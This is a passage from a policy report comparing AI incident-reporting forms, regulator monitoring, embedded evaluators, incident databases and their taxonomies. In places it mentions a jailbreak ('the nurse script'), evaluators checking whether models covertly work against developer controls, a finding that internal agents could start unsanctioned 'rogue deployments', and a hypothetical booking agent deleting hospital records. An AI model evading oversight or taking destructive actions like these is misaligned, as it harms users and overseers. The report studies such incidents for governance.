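A full form would let an analyst sort incidents by sector, cause or affected group without deciding in advance which mattered. But a company often won't know all the answers when it first reports. Sidhu and colleagues say that questions about how many users were harmed and whether the harm can be remedied may be better left optional or saved for a follow-up. A company that has to answer them too early will guess, and the authority may not be able to tell the guesses from the measurements. Some of the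 standard fields also lack a standard scale. Dixon and Frase list seven factors that bear on severity but leave the rating system for later work, so two companies could rate the same incident differently.

A less demanding option is a common core, a small set of fields that every report must contain in the same form, with the rest left free. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that comes fairly close. Under their principles, reporters would file in linked stages, the first covering only what they can reasonably be expected to know. They would mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The authority would give every incident an ID, which would prevent the double counting that the EU form allows. The template requires the model name and version, the type of harm and the suspected causes, but makes the numbers of people affected optional. Reports would also be machine-readable, so researchers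 could add more detailed labels later.

With this template, the authority would have a fair chance of finding the nurse script. It would have three start dates in the same week, three model names and three accounts of what happened, and an official who read them together might notice that a nurse appears in each account. This assumes that B investigated its complaints closely enough to find the conversations behind them. If B reported only that customers were unhappy with medical answers, improving the form would not help.

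The template's initial and follow-up reports still have no fields for how much people used the system or how the company found the problem. They also have no dedicated field for the prompt, whereas the OECD has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident. A core set of fields designed to find patterns across models would need all three, and explaining how a problem was found would take a developer almost no effort.

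The most ambitious proposal is to standardise monitoring as well as reporting. The argument for it is strong in principle, because even reports on identical forms aren't comparable if one company searches every conversation and another waits for complaints. Sidhu and colleagues offer monitoring guidelines alongside their template. Companies would set a target for how quickly they detect incidents, combine automated detection with human reports, log every change to a model or its safety filters, and record how many alerts turn out to be false.

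The record of false alerts could change how an authority reads company C's figures. On 10 million conversations a quarter, C's flags rose from 1,700 to 2,000. Suppose reviewers found that 40 per cent of the earlier flags and 50 per cent of the later ones were false. The number of real cases would have fallen from 1,020 to 1,000, and the apparent rise would have come entirely from a less accurate filter.

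But companies following these guidelines would still choose their own detection targets and decide how many false alerts to tolerate. Sidhu and colleagues warn that their principles conflict, since logs detailed enough to trace an incident may contain private data. They describe monitoring as a complex design problem rather than a checklist. Disclosure would be easier to standardise than monitoring methods. A common core of disclosures could include which detector each company used, when the company changed it and how often the detector was wrong.

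### What common forms cost in finance and cybersecurity

Companies may object that common rules mean more paperwork. Neither Perset and colleagues nor Dixon and Frase estimate how long their forms would take to complete, so the best evidence comes from industries that already report incidents to several authorities.

US cybersecurity reporting shows the problems that arise without a common form. According to Paper Notes' summary of Wei and Heim's paper, its case study covers more than 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. A company hit by a single attack may have to describe it to several of these agencies, each with its own questions. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form where practicable. The burden comes largely from the number of different forms, so a shared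 form would reduce it.

The same could happen in AI. A developer of the most capable models may soon have to report the same event to the AI Office, California, New York and Illinois. If all four accepted the same core, the developer could write it once and add whatever else each law requires. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a single federal hub, probably run by NIST, that would take standardised reports from companies, researchers and the public and keep sensitive technical details within government. Another reason to keep the core short is that a common form saves no work for a small company that reports to one authority, and may add some if the company has to change its logs to fill in new fields.

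Financial regulators have done more to agree on a format. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). It standardises the information that financial firms report about operational incidents, including cyberattacks. Some items are optional, and each authority can decide how much of the format to adopt. This flexibility makes it easier for countries to agree, but authorities that adopt different parts can compare only the parts they share. The OECD's framework carries the same risk because most of its fields are optional.

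Common reporting may also be easier in finance than in AI. A bank knows when its payment system is down, and two banks would probably record the same outage similarly. Two AI companies can look at the same conversation and disagree about whether the model did anything wrong. Finance is therefore good evidence that competitors and regulators can agree on a form, but weak evidence that AI companies' answers would be comparable.

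The AI Act's exemption for sectors with equivalent reporting rules also limits duplication. Banks and other financial firms in the EU already report major IT incidents on standardised templates under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. They will therefore file a separate AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. However, the exemption leaves reports about a shared model scattered among regulators.

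The Commission's draft high-risk form partly addresses this with a field where the provider lists the other authorities it has notified and the law that required it to. The field is quick to fill in and helps officials find related reports. But it appears only on reports made under the AI Act, so when a bank's incident is exempt, the AI authority never receives the form listing where else the incident was reported.

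## The case for regulators collecting comparable evidence themselves

A developer can report only what it has noticed, however good the form is. People who take the third position conclude that an authority should gather some evidence itself, using the same method at every company.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should take the lead because companies have little incentive to publish what they know and outside researchers have little access. It uses "interconnected" to mean linking information about which products and industries use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. It also recommends tying each finding to a remedy. For example, an authority could match incidents with logs of a model's reasoning to work out which safeguard was missing.

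### What linked monitoring would collect

Several companies may each hold part of this information. OpenAI both develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT, but Mistral's largest model also runs on Microsoft's servers, where other companies can build products on it. Stein and colleagues suggest nine data points governments could start with.

| Data point | Who usually has it | What an authority could do with it | Drawback |
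|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Model hosts | Measure how fast AI products are spreading | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by sector | Model hosts | Find critical sectors that rely too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Use by region | Model hosts | Compare economic results with AI use | Also commercially sensitive |
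| Downtime per month | Model hosts | Limit the harm from outages | Competition already keeps downtime low |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Application developers | Decide which uses to regulate first | Also commercially sensitive |
| Use of tools, such as web browsing | Application developers | Judge how far systems can act alone | May expose proprietary information |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Application developers | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree to share may be unusual |
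| Declined requests and closed accounts | Often clearer to outside observers | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies for detecting less; informs attackers |
| Incidents | Often clearer to outside observers | Prevent repeats and respond to crises | Cost; disagreement about what an incident is |

This data would be good at revealing shared dependence. In the earlier example of twenty hiring tools built on one model, the company hosting the model knows who its customers are, so a regulator could find the connection missing from all twenty reports with one request to that company.

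The same data would be much worse at revealing rare misuse. Suppose 5 per cent of company C's 10 million conversations in a quarter are about medicine. Even if the nurse script caused all 300 of C's extra flags, it would add only 0.06 per cent to those 500,000 conversations, which is too little to notice. Figures for declined requests wouldn't help, because the model doesn't decline a request when a jailbreak succeeds. Of the nine data points, only the chat logs and the incidents could contain the script.

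Stein and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration links population-level data on drugs to individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug as a result. Accident investigators have helped to cut transport deaths sharply, though only in high-income countries. These are reasonable precedents, but no government has yet shown that the method works on AI. Requests to companies also cannot cover all AI use, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) at home, which leaves no records with a host.

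### Asking every company the same questions

An authority could ask AI companies for comparable data directly. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it make businesses answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest both as models for AI. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies that answer may be the ones with the least to hide. Binding requests avoid this problem if the officials who write them know enough about AI to request the right data.

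Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already request information from providers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply. It is less certain whether the Commission could use this compliance power to run a regular survey of every provider.

So far the AI Office has mostly encouraged companies to study usage themselves. On 17 July 2026 it met companies that have signed the Code of Practice and explained how analysis of model usage can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5. According to Maiziere (2026), in techUK's trade association newsletter *Dispatch from Brussels*, the AI Office reasoned that evidence of real use complements tests done before release and feeds into several stages of risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes this information as helping providers assess risks. Neither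 account mentions a common set of usage categories. Without one, company A could sort conversations by topic and company C by type of user, and the AI Office would again be unable to compare their analyses.

When each company chooses what to look for, one may catch what another misses. If the AI Office set the categories for all of them, their figures would be comparable, but a bad choice would leave the same blind spot everywhere. For example, a survey with a category for medical questions but none for role-play would produce comparable figures from all three companies, but none would show the nurse case.

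### Hearing from users

An authority can also collect complaints directly, through one channel for every company's users. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, and Stein and colleagues mention an ombudsman that citizens could report AI harms to. A shared channel would help with company B's complaints, because users could send the authority screenshots of conversations that B may never have looked up.

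People reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in Yan and colleagues' 2025 study of cloud services. An authority that collected only the output of companies' monitors could therefore miss many problems that people catch.

The figure gives limited support for a public complaints channel. It covers only reported incidents, so it can't show how many incidents went unnoticed by both people and monitors. It also doesn't show whether people would report problems to a regulator. Customers quickly notice when a cloud service stops working, but a wrong dose can look plausible to a patient, and an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly may not know that the company used one. For harms like these, users' share of the reports could be far lower than 38.3 per cent.

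### Testing models from outside

Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign the Code also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with access from all three companies could run the same test questions on all three assistants, which would remove most differences in definition and detection.

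However, each company chooses its evaluators by its own published criteria, so the same evaluator might be accepted by A but not by C. Tests also show only how a model responds to prompts the evaluator has thought of. An evaluator who already had the nurse script could find out in an afternoon which assistants it works on, but would otherwise need luck to discover it.

### Assessors inside the companies

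In autumn 2026, two developers went further and let outsiders work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

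In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An authority could not have got that second conclusion from Anthropic's own documents.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and that OpenAI decides on any requests for more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of it (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program;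 researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he thinks all four organisations are good choices.

The table draws on his quotations from OpenAI and on the assessors' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Some of the conditions |
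|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research, and its risk reports | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); probably also its monitoring systems | One selected run, within agreed access and resources |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
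| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These assessments mostly cover models being trained or used by the companies' own staff. None covers what the public does with released products, so an embedded assessor would probably never come across the nurse script. The assessments are better suited to catching failures like the July 2026 breakouts.

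The companies invited the assessors in themselves, and none of these arrangements is with a regulator. The unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Can METR compare what it learns?

METR is the only one of these assessors working inside both companies, so it could in principle notice that they share a problem. It is unclear whether its agreements let it combine confidential findings from the two, and its internal rules make this difficult by default. In February 2026, METR explained that only researchers involved in evaluating a non-public model can see what the model writes, and that they refer to the model by a codename (METR, 2026). A METR researcher who found an odd failure at OpenAI might therefore not be free to ask a colleague at Anthropic whether Claude does the same thing.

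METR has once combined confidential information from several AI companies, with their permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published a single report, which no company had the right to block. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

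No single company could have produced this finding about the group, which makes it the best precedent for the third position. But the companies took part voluntarily, and until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left without METR disclosing that. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A regulator might therefore learn from such a report that the industry has a problem without learning which company has it worst.

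### What a regulator would need to do better

Staffing would be the first difficulty. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and METR has six at Anthropic. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover at most 15 companies. Placing six people at each would take 90, nearly as many as the chairs wanted for the AI Office's entire safety unit. The authority could instead pay outside groups or send one team from company to company, but a team that visits each company once a year could easily miss a jailbreak that spreads in a week. Expertise is also scarce. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

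Redaction may be an easier problem for a regulator to solve than for a nonprofit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redaction and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers can't check the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason not to publish the evidence but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator that can hold it in confidence.

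However, Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring. An authority would therefore need to publish at least a list of the problems it found in more than one company, even if it kept the evidence confidential.

The assessors' reports may also be as incompatible as the developers'. METR is studying the pace of research at Anthropic and a training run at OpenAI, so even its own two sets of findings won't be comparable. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Two competent assessors could therefore examine similar models, choose different tests and disagree,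 and an official reading their reports would not know whether the difference came from the models or the tests.

Some common standards are emerging. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should help readers see what each assessor was able to do. But two assessors can work under identical conditions and still measure different things. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for its assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a fault in one product, but if the same fault affects other companies, they need to hear about it during the delay.

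A regulator could improve on this without taking over the assessments. It could write one or two questions that every embedded assessor must answer by the same method, and require that it receive the answers unredacted. METR already gives the European AI Office technical assistance, so the two have a working relationship. Developers would have to agree to this, or legislators would have to require it, because each developer currently settles the scope separately with each assessor.

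## Can incidents recorded under different definitions be pooled?

Researchers and volunteers have recorded AI incidents in public databases for years, and each database has its own definition of an incident. This makes the databases a good test of what an authority could do with incompatible reports. If researchers can combine them into one dataset without distorting the data, an authority might be able to do the same with developers' reports.

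A hypothetical event helps compare the definitions. An AI agent that manages a hospital's bookings deletes the appointment records. Staff restore them from a backup before any patient is harmed.

### How the main collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. AIID includes near misses, defining an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. It also has a category for variants, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with similar causes and harms to an incident already in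 the database. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the editors have developed their guidelines over years as technologies and harms changed, so old and new entries may follow different rules even within AIID.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is much larger and mostly automated. It takes clusters of news articles from a news intelligence platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events that caused harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm. AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story published weeks later as a second incident.

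The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has the broadest scope, covering events that harm people or could harm them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository contains more than 2,200 incidents. Agarwal and Nene object to some of its entries, such as one about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused the smog. The entry makes sense in a collection of controversies, but anyone counting AI failures would have to remove it.

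The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label AIID's reports and adds no events of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. Pooling the tracker with AIID would therefore count the same incidents twice.

All these collections depend on what becomes public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the event and report it, then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If half of all events passed each filter, fewer than 2 per cent would get through all six. Dramatic events reported in English have the best chance. The hospital's deleted appointments would have a poor chance, because nobody was hurt and the hospital has little reason to tell a journalist.

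### Taxonomies of harm and taxonomies of cause

Once an event is in a database, someone has to label it. The AI Harm Framework from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's domain taxonomy also aims to classify harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, but some subdomains look more like causes. "Lack of capability or robustness", for instance, describes how a system failed and doesn't indicate whether anyone was hurt. AIAAIC labels an event's sector, technology, purpose and impacts, and an extension of its taxonomy divides harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories.

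Other taxonomies classify causes. GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because news stories usually reveal a system's goal but seldom the exact fault. MIT's simpler causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

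AIID hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the full database. A researcher who searches AIID for one technical failure will therefore miss every incident that nobody has labelled for it. The MIT tracker partly fills this gap by labelling incidents automatically.

Even experts who use the same taxonomy often disagree. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of 10 incidents and followed the same instructions. The study measured their agreement with a weighted form of kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky matches. In its basic form, Cohen's kappa is

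κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa measures how far coders agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If two coders agree on 90 per cent of cases and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.8. The weighted form also counts near agreement on a scale as partial agreement. The reviewers scored only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels.

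Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but Mengesha and colleagues also found only moderate agreement on a narrower task. Human raters decided whether incidents matched a precisely worded question, and their agreement scores averaged 0.56 for injuries from self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. Some inconsistency would therefore remain even if every database adopted the same definition and categories.

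### Who would record the hospital's deleted appointments

The table applies each collection's definition, and the legal definitions from earlier in the report, to the hospital event.

| Collection or law | Would it include the event? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if someone submits a public account of it | Incident (a "near harm") |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if the news covers it | Probably hazard; incident if the outage counts as disrupting critical infrastructure |
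| AIAAIC Repository | Yes, if it becomes public | Incident, as a disruption that "potentially causes harm" |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Only if AIID has it | Probably "lack of capability or robustness"; caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | None; "serious incident" if a patient had died and the system was high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | No, unless it plausibly connects to a serious incident | Near miss, as background |
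| California and New York | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk | "Critical safety incident" |

Under Article 73, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, and the backup makes this one reversible. An agent that only books appointments may not count as a high-risk system anyway. The databases could all include the event, but none of the laws would normally require anyone to report it.

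The labels could vary too. A coder using MIT's domains might label the incident as a lack of robustness, or as the agent pursuing its own goal against the hospital's wishes. If an attacker had hidden instructions in a booking request, the right label would be "security vulnerability". The correct label depends on details that a short report may leave out.

### Lost labels and missing events

A missing or wrong label is usually a small problem, because a researcher can add or correct it years later if AIID has a detailed article about the hospital.

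Events that nobody recorded are a much bigger problem, because relabelling can't recover them. Suppose ten hospitals use booking agents from five companies, and all ten agents delete records after the same calendar software update. Nine hospitals restore their backups in time, but at the tenth, a patient misses an urgent scan and dies. A collection limited to actual harm would contain only the death, and an investigator would naturally look for a fault in that one company's product. If the collection also included near misses, it could contain all ten events, and the calendar update would be fairly easy to spot as the common cause.

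A partial remedy is capture–recapture, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have both missed. If one list has 100 cases, the other has 80, and 40 are on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. Between them the lists contain 140 cases, so about 60 are missing. But the calculation assumes that the lists are independent, and Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources. This would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low. Even from a perfect estimate, the investigator would learn only that nine events were missing, not that a calendar update was involved.

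Databases can also count the same events in different units. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM had 85 matching entries for the United States in 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, but their estimated harm count was between 10,014 and 110,025 because two of them described whole populations of users or chatbots. Adding the two databases' totals would produce a meaningless number unless a researcher first read the entries and corrected for the difference.

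### Can an authority translate the reports afterwards?

Opponents of common reporting rules can reasonably reply that developers could record incidents in whatever way suits them, and the authority could translate the reports into a common form later. It could use mapping tables, ontologies or language models.

A mapping table lists which field or category in one database corresponds to which in another. It works well for simple facts, such as matching AIID's "alleged deployer" to AIAAIC's "deployer", but it can't supply missing information. Agarwal and Nene's comparison shows that AIID had no field for an application's name, technology or purpose, AIAAIC had none for the affected parties, and neither had one for severity or cause. Categories are harder to map than fields, because one category may correspond to several in another database. If a database files every political deepfake under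 "misinformation", a researcher translating into MIT's subdomains has to know who made each fake, which the original label doesn't record. A deepfake that a campaign spread might belong under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", and one of unknown origin under "false or misleading information".

An ontology is a machine-readable set of concepts with defined relations between them, so it can express more than a table. In October 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues described two they had built around the EU AI Act and international standards. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 concepts, such as "AI deployer" and "risk source", and 61 relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower terms, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

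AIRO could describe the hospital event fairly well. It separates a consequence, the direct outcome of a risk, from an impact, the effect on people, society or the environment. The deleted records would be a consequence, the backup would be a risk control, and there would be no impact on patients. An authority could then find near misses in several databases by searching for consequences without impacts, whatever each database called them. AIRO also has a concept for general-purpose models, which could help link products built on the same model.

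But somebody would first have to convert every report into AIRO's terms. Golpayegani and colleagues did this by hand for three cases: Uber's facial recognition checks on drivers, a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and an invented exam-monitoring tool. They deliberately chose real cases that had detailed documentation. They did not measure how often two people would describe the same incident the same way, so the error rate of the conversion is unknown. VAIR has only four types of consequence and five of impact, and they say it isn't meant to be exhaustive. Translating AIAAIC's 69 subcategories of harm into VAIR as it stands would probably lose a lot of detail.

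### How well language models recode incidents

Language models can convert incident records to a common definition much faster than people can, which makes the case for pooling much stronger than it was a few years ago. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far. It pooled the incident databases AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to compare incidents with the AI risks that companies disclose to US investors.

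They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. If an event appeared only in AIM, they used a language model to check whether harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it, and dropped the event if not. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records apart when in doubt, because merging two different incidents erases one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, fewer than AIM alone had listed a few months earlier.

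A model then assigned each incident to one of MIT's 24 subdomains and identified the companies involved. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels overall agreed almost perfectly with a human coder's (kappa 0.92). A second model agreed with the first at 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only at 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. Both models were versions of Claude, so they may share some mistakes. The instructions included rules for close calls, one of which counts an AI agent deleting files as a failure of capability or robustness. With that rule, two coders would be much more likely to give the hospital event the same label.

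These impressive results suggest that incompatible labels are no longer a serious obstacle to pooling. The other incompatibilities are harder to remove. The check for actual harm applied only to events that AIM alone had recorded. The hospital event would stay in the pool if AIID had recorded it, but would drop out if only AIM had listed it as a hazard. The pool still mixes definitions, and its users could mistake differences between them for a real pattern.

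Dates are another weak point. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents had sources that gave the date the harm began. Where both dates were known, the database's date was typically 117 days after the harm began. Someone looking for three companies whose problems began in the same week, as in the nurse example, could easily miss them. The pool also often lacks information about whose AI was involved, which is the most important fact for finding cross-model patterns. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the sources did not include the name of any company that had provided or deployed the system.

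Results from other studies are more mixed:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Eight models label 10 incidents | Four did worse than chance on the EU AI Act's risk levels; with a revised prompt, the best model matched the human baseline on all five taxonomies |
| Mengesha and colleagues | One model decides whether incidents match a question | Average kappa with humans of 0.69 and 0.81, against 0.56 and 0.68 between humans |

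The MIT AI Risk Initiative revised its prompt on the same 10 incidents it used for the final test, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The initial failure still matters, because an authority that wanted to pool reports made under different laws would need a model to apply legal categories. Mengesha and colleagues used an older and cheaper model than the best available. It did well on average, but when it had to judge only whether the right kind of self-driving accident had occurred, its kappa with humans was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between humans. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used a model to label the responses to incidents, and on 300 records the model agreed with each of two annotators more than they agreed with each other.

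These figures measure agreement with people, so they are not strictly error rates. People often disagree among themselves, and there are no verified answers to check either the people or the models against. A model can agree with people because both misread a vague article.

The type of text also affects the results. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used three models to sort 6,297 security advisories and 342 news-style entries from AIAAIC into a single taxonomy. It warns that the counts for the news-style entries are based on weaker measurement. Reports from developers could vary just as much. If company A sends engineering notes and company B sends customer complaints, a model might classify A's reports more accurately, and the authority could mistake that gap in accuracy for a difference between the products.

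A model also needs a description of each incident. Allmendinger and colleagues gave theirs the full text of the news articles about each one. California's form requires only a short statement of what happened, which might be enough for the hospital event if the developer wrote it carefully. But if company A reports only a total of 40 jailbreaks, no model can determine how many of them involved a nurse.

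### Why the taxonomies need not be merged

There is a good case for keeping the taxonomies separate, because they serve different users. A hospital's engineers want to know why the agent deleted the records, and GMF would help them find similar faults. A health ministry may care more about how many patients such failures hurt, and CSET's categories would suit it better. As Sidhu and colleagues noted, one database can hold both sets of labels. AIID's founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, and designed the database to allow for this.

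Merging categories can also change the findings. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. When they used MIT's 24 subdomains, companies had failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 98 per cent of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the press. When they used the seven broad domains instead, the figure fell to 58 per cent. The companies' disclosures were the same in both comparisons, but the broad domains combined harm to the information ecosystem with ordinary chatbot errors, which companies do mention.

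Even the 24 subdomains are too broad for some purposes. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers crashes of Tesla cars, the poor performance of robots in Tesla's factories, and the hospital's booking agent, so a rise in that category across five companies would be weak evidence of a shared fault. An investigator would have to search the descriptions to find the calendar update.

This argument for several taxonomies is convincing, but it applies only to labels. It doesn't justify letting one company report near misses while another reports only deaths. An authority could let developers keep their own categories and have a language model add any others the authority needs, as long as every developer reports the same kinds of event and describes each one in enough detail.

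## Can drug-safety statistics find patterns in AI reports?

Once an authority has thousands of AI reports in one database under the same labels, it still has to work out which ones point to a new problem. Drug regulators have done this with drug reports for decades. Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and drug companies after a drug goes on sale, and search them for patterns. Specialists call this work pharmacovigilance.

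*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "adverse event reporting" for AI and listed the US vaccine reporting system among the precedents. One reason to borrow drug-safety statistics as well is that they work without exposure data. A database of drug reports doesn't show how many people took each drug, and an AI authority may not know how many people used each model.

### From one doctor's suspicion to a safety warning

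A doctor who suspects that a new tablet gave a patient a rash can report the rash without showing that the tablet caused it. Drug regulators' methods rely on large numbers of such ambiguous cases. Article 73 sets a stricter causal test, so AI providers could leave many comparable cases unreported.

Drug companies send safety reports in E2B, a standard electronic format from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and industry associations. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E2B (R3) Electronic transmission of individual case safety reports (ICSRs)* lists what a report contains, including the sender, the original source and the patient's characteristics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began accepting the latest version in January 2024 and made it compulsory for its main electronic gateway on 1 October 2026, according to the FDA's *Electronic Submission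 of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026). Moving to the new version took nearly three years, even though the industry already had a common format.

In the new version, reporters judge how serious each event is, instead of making a single judgement on the whole case as they did in the old one. AI reports may also need a separate judgement for each event, since one conversation could contain both a rude reply and advice to take a lethal dose of a drug.

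Coders then translate each description into MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and companies share. If one patient complains of a "racing heart" and another of a "pounding chest", a coder can file both under "palpitations". That term belongs to broader groups, so an analyst can search for palpitations alone or for all heart disorders. No AI taxonomy is as widely accepted.

Next, the regulator looks for duplicates. The doctor, the patient and the manufacturer may all report the same rash, and three reports of one rash could look like the start of a pattern. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found many duplicates among safety notices about AI medical devices. They collected 686 relevant notices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries, and only 179 remained after they removed the duplicates.

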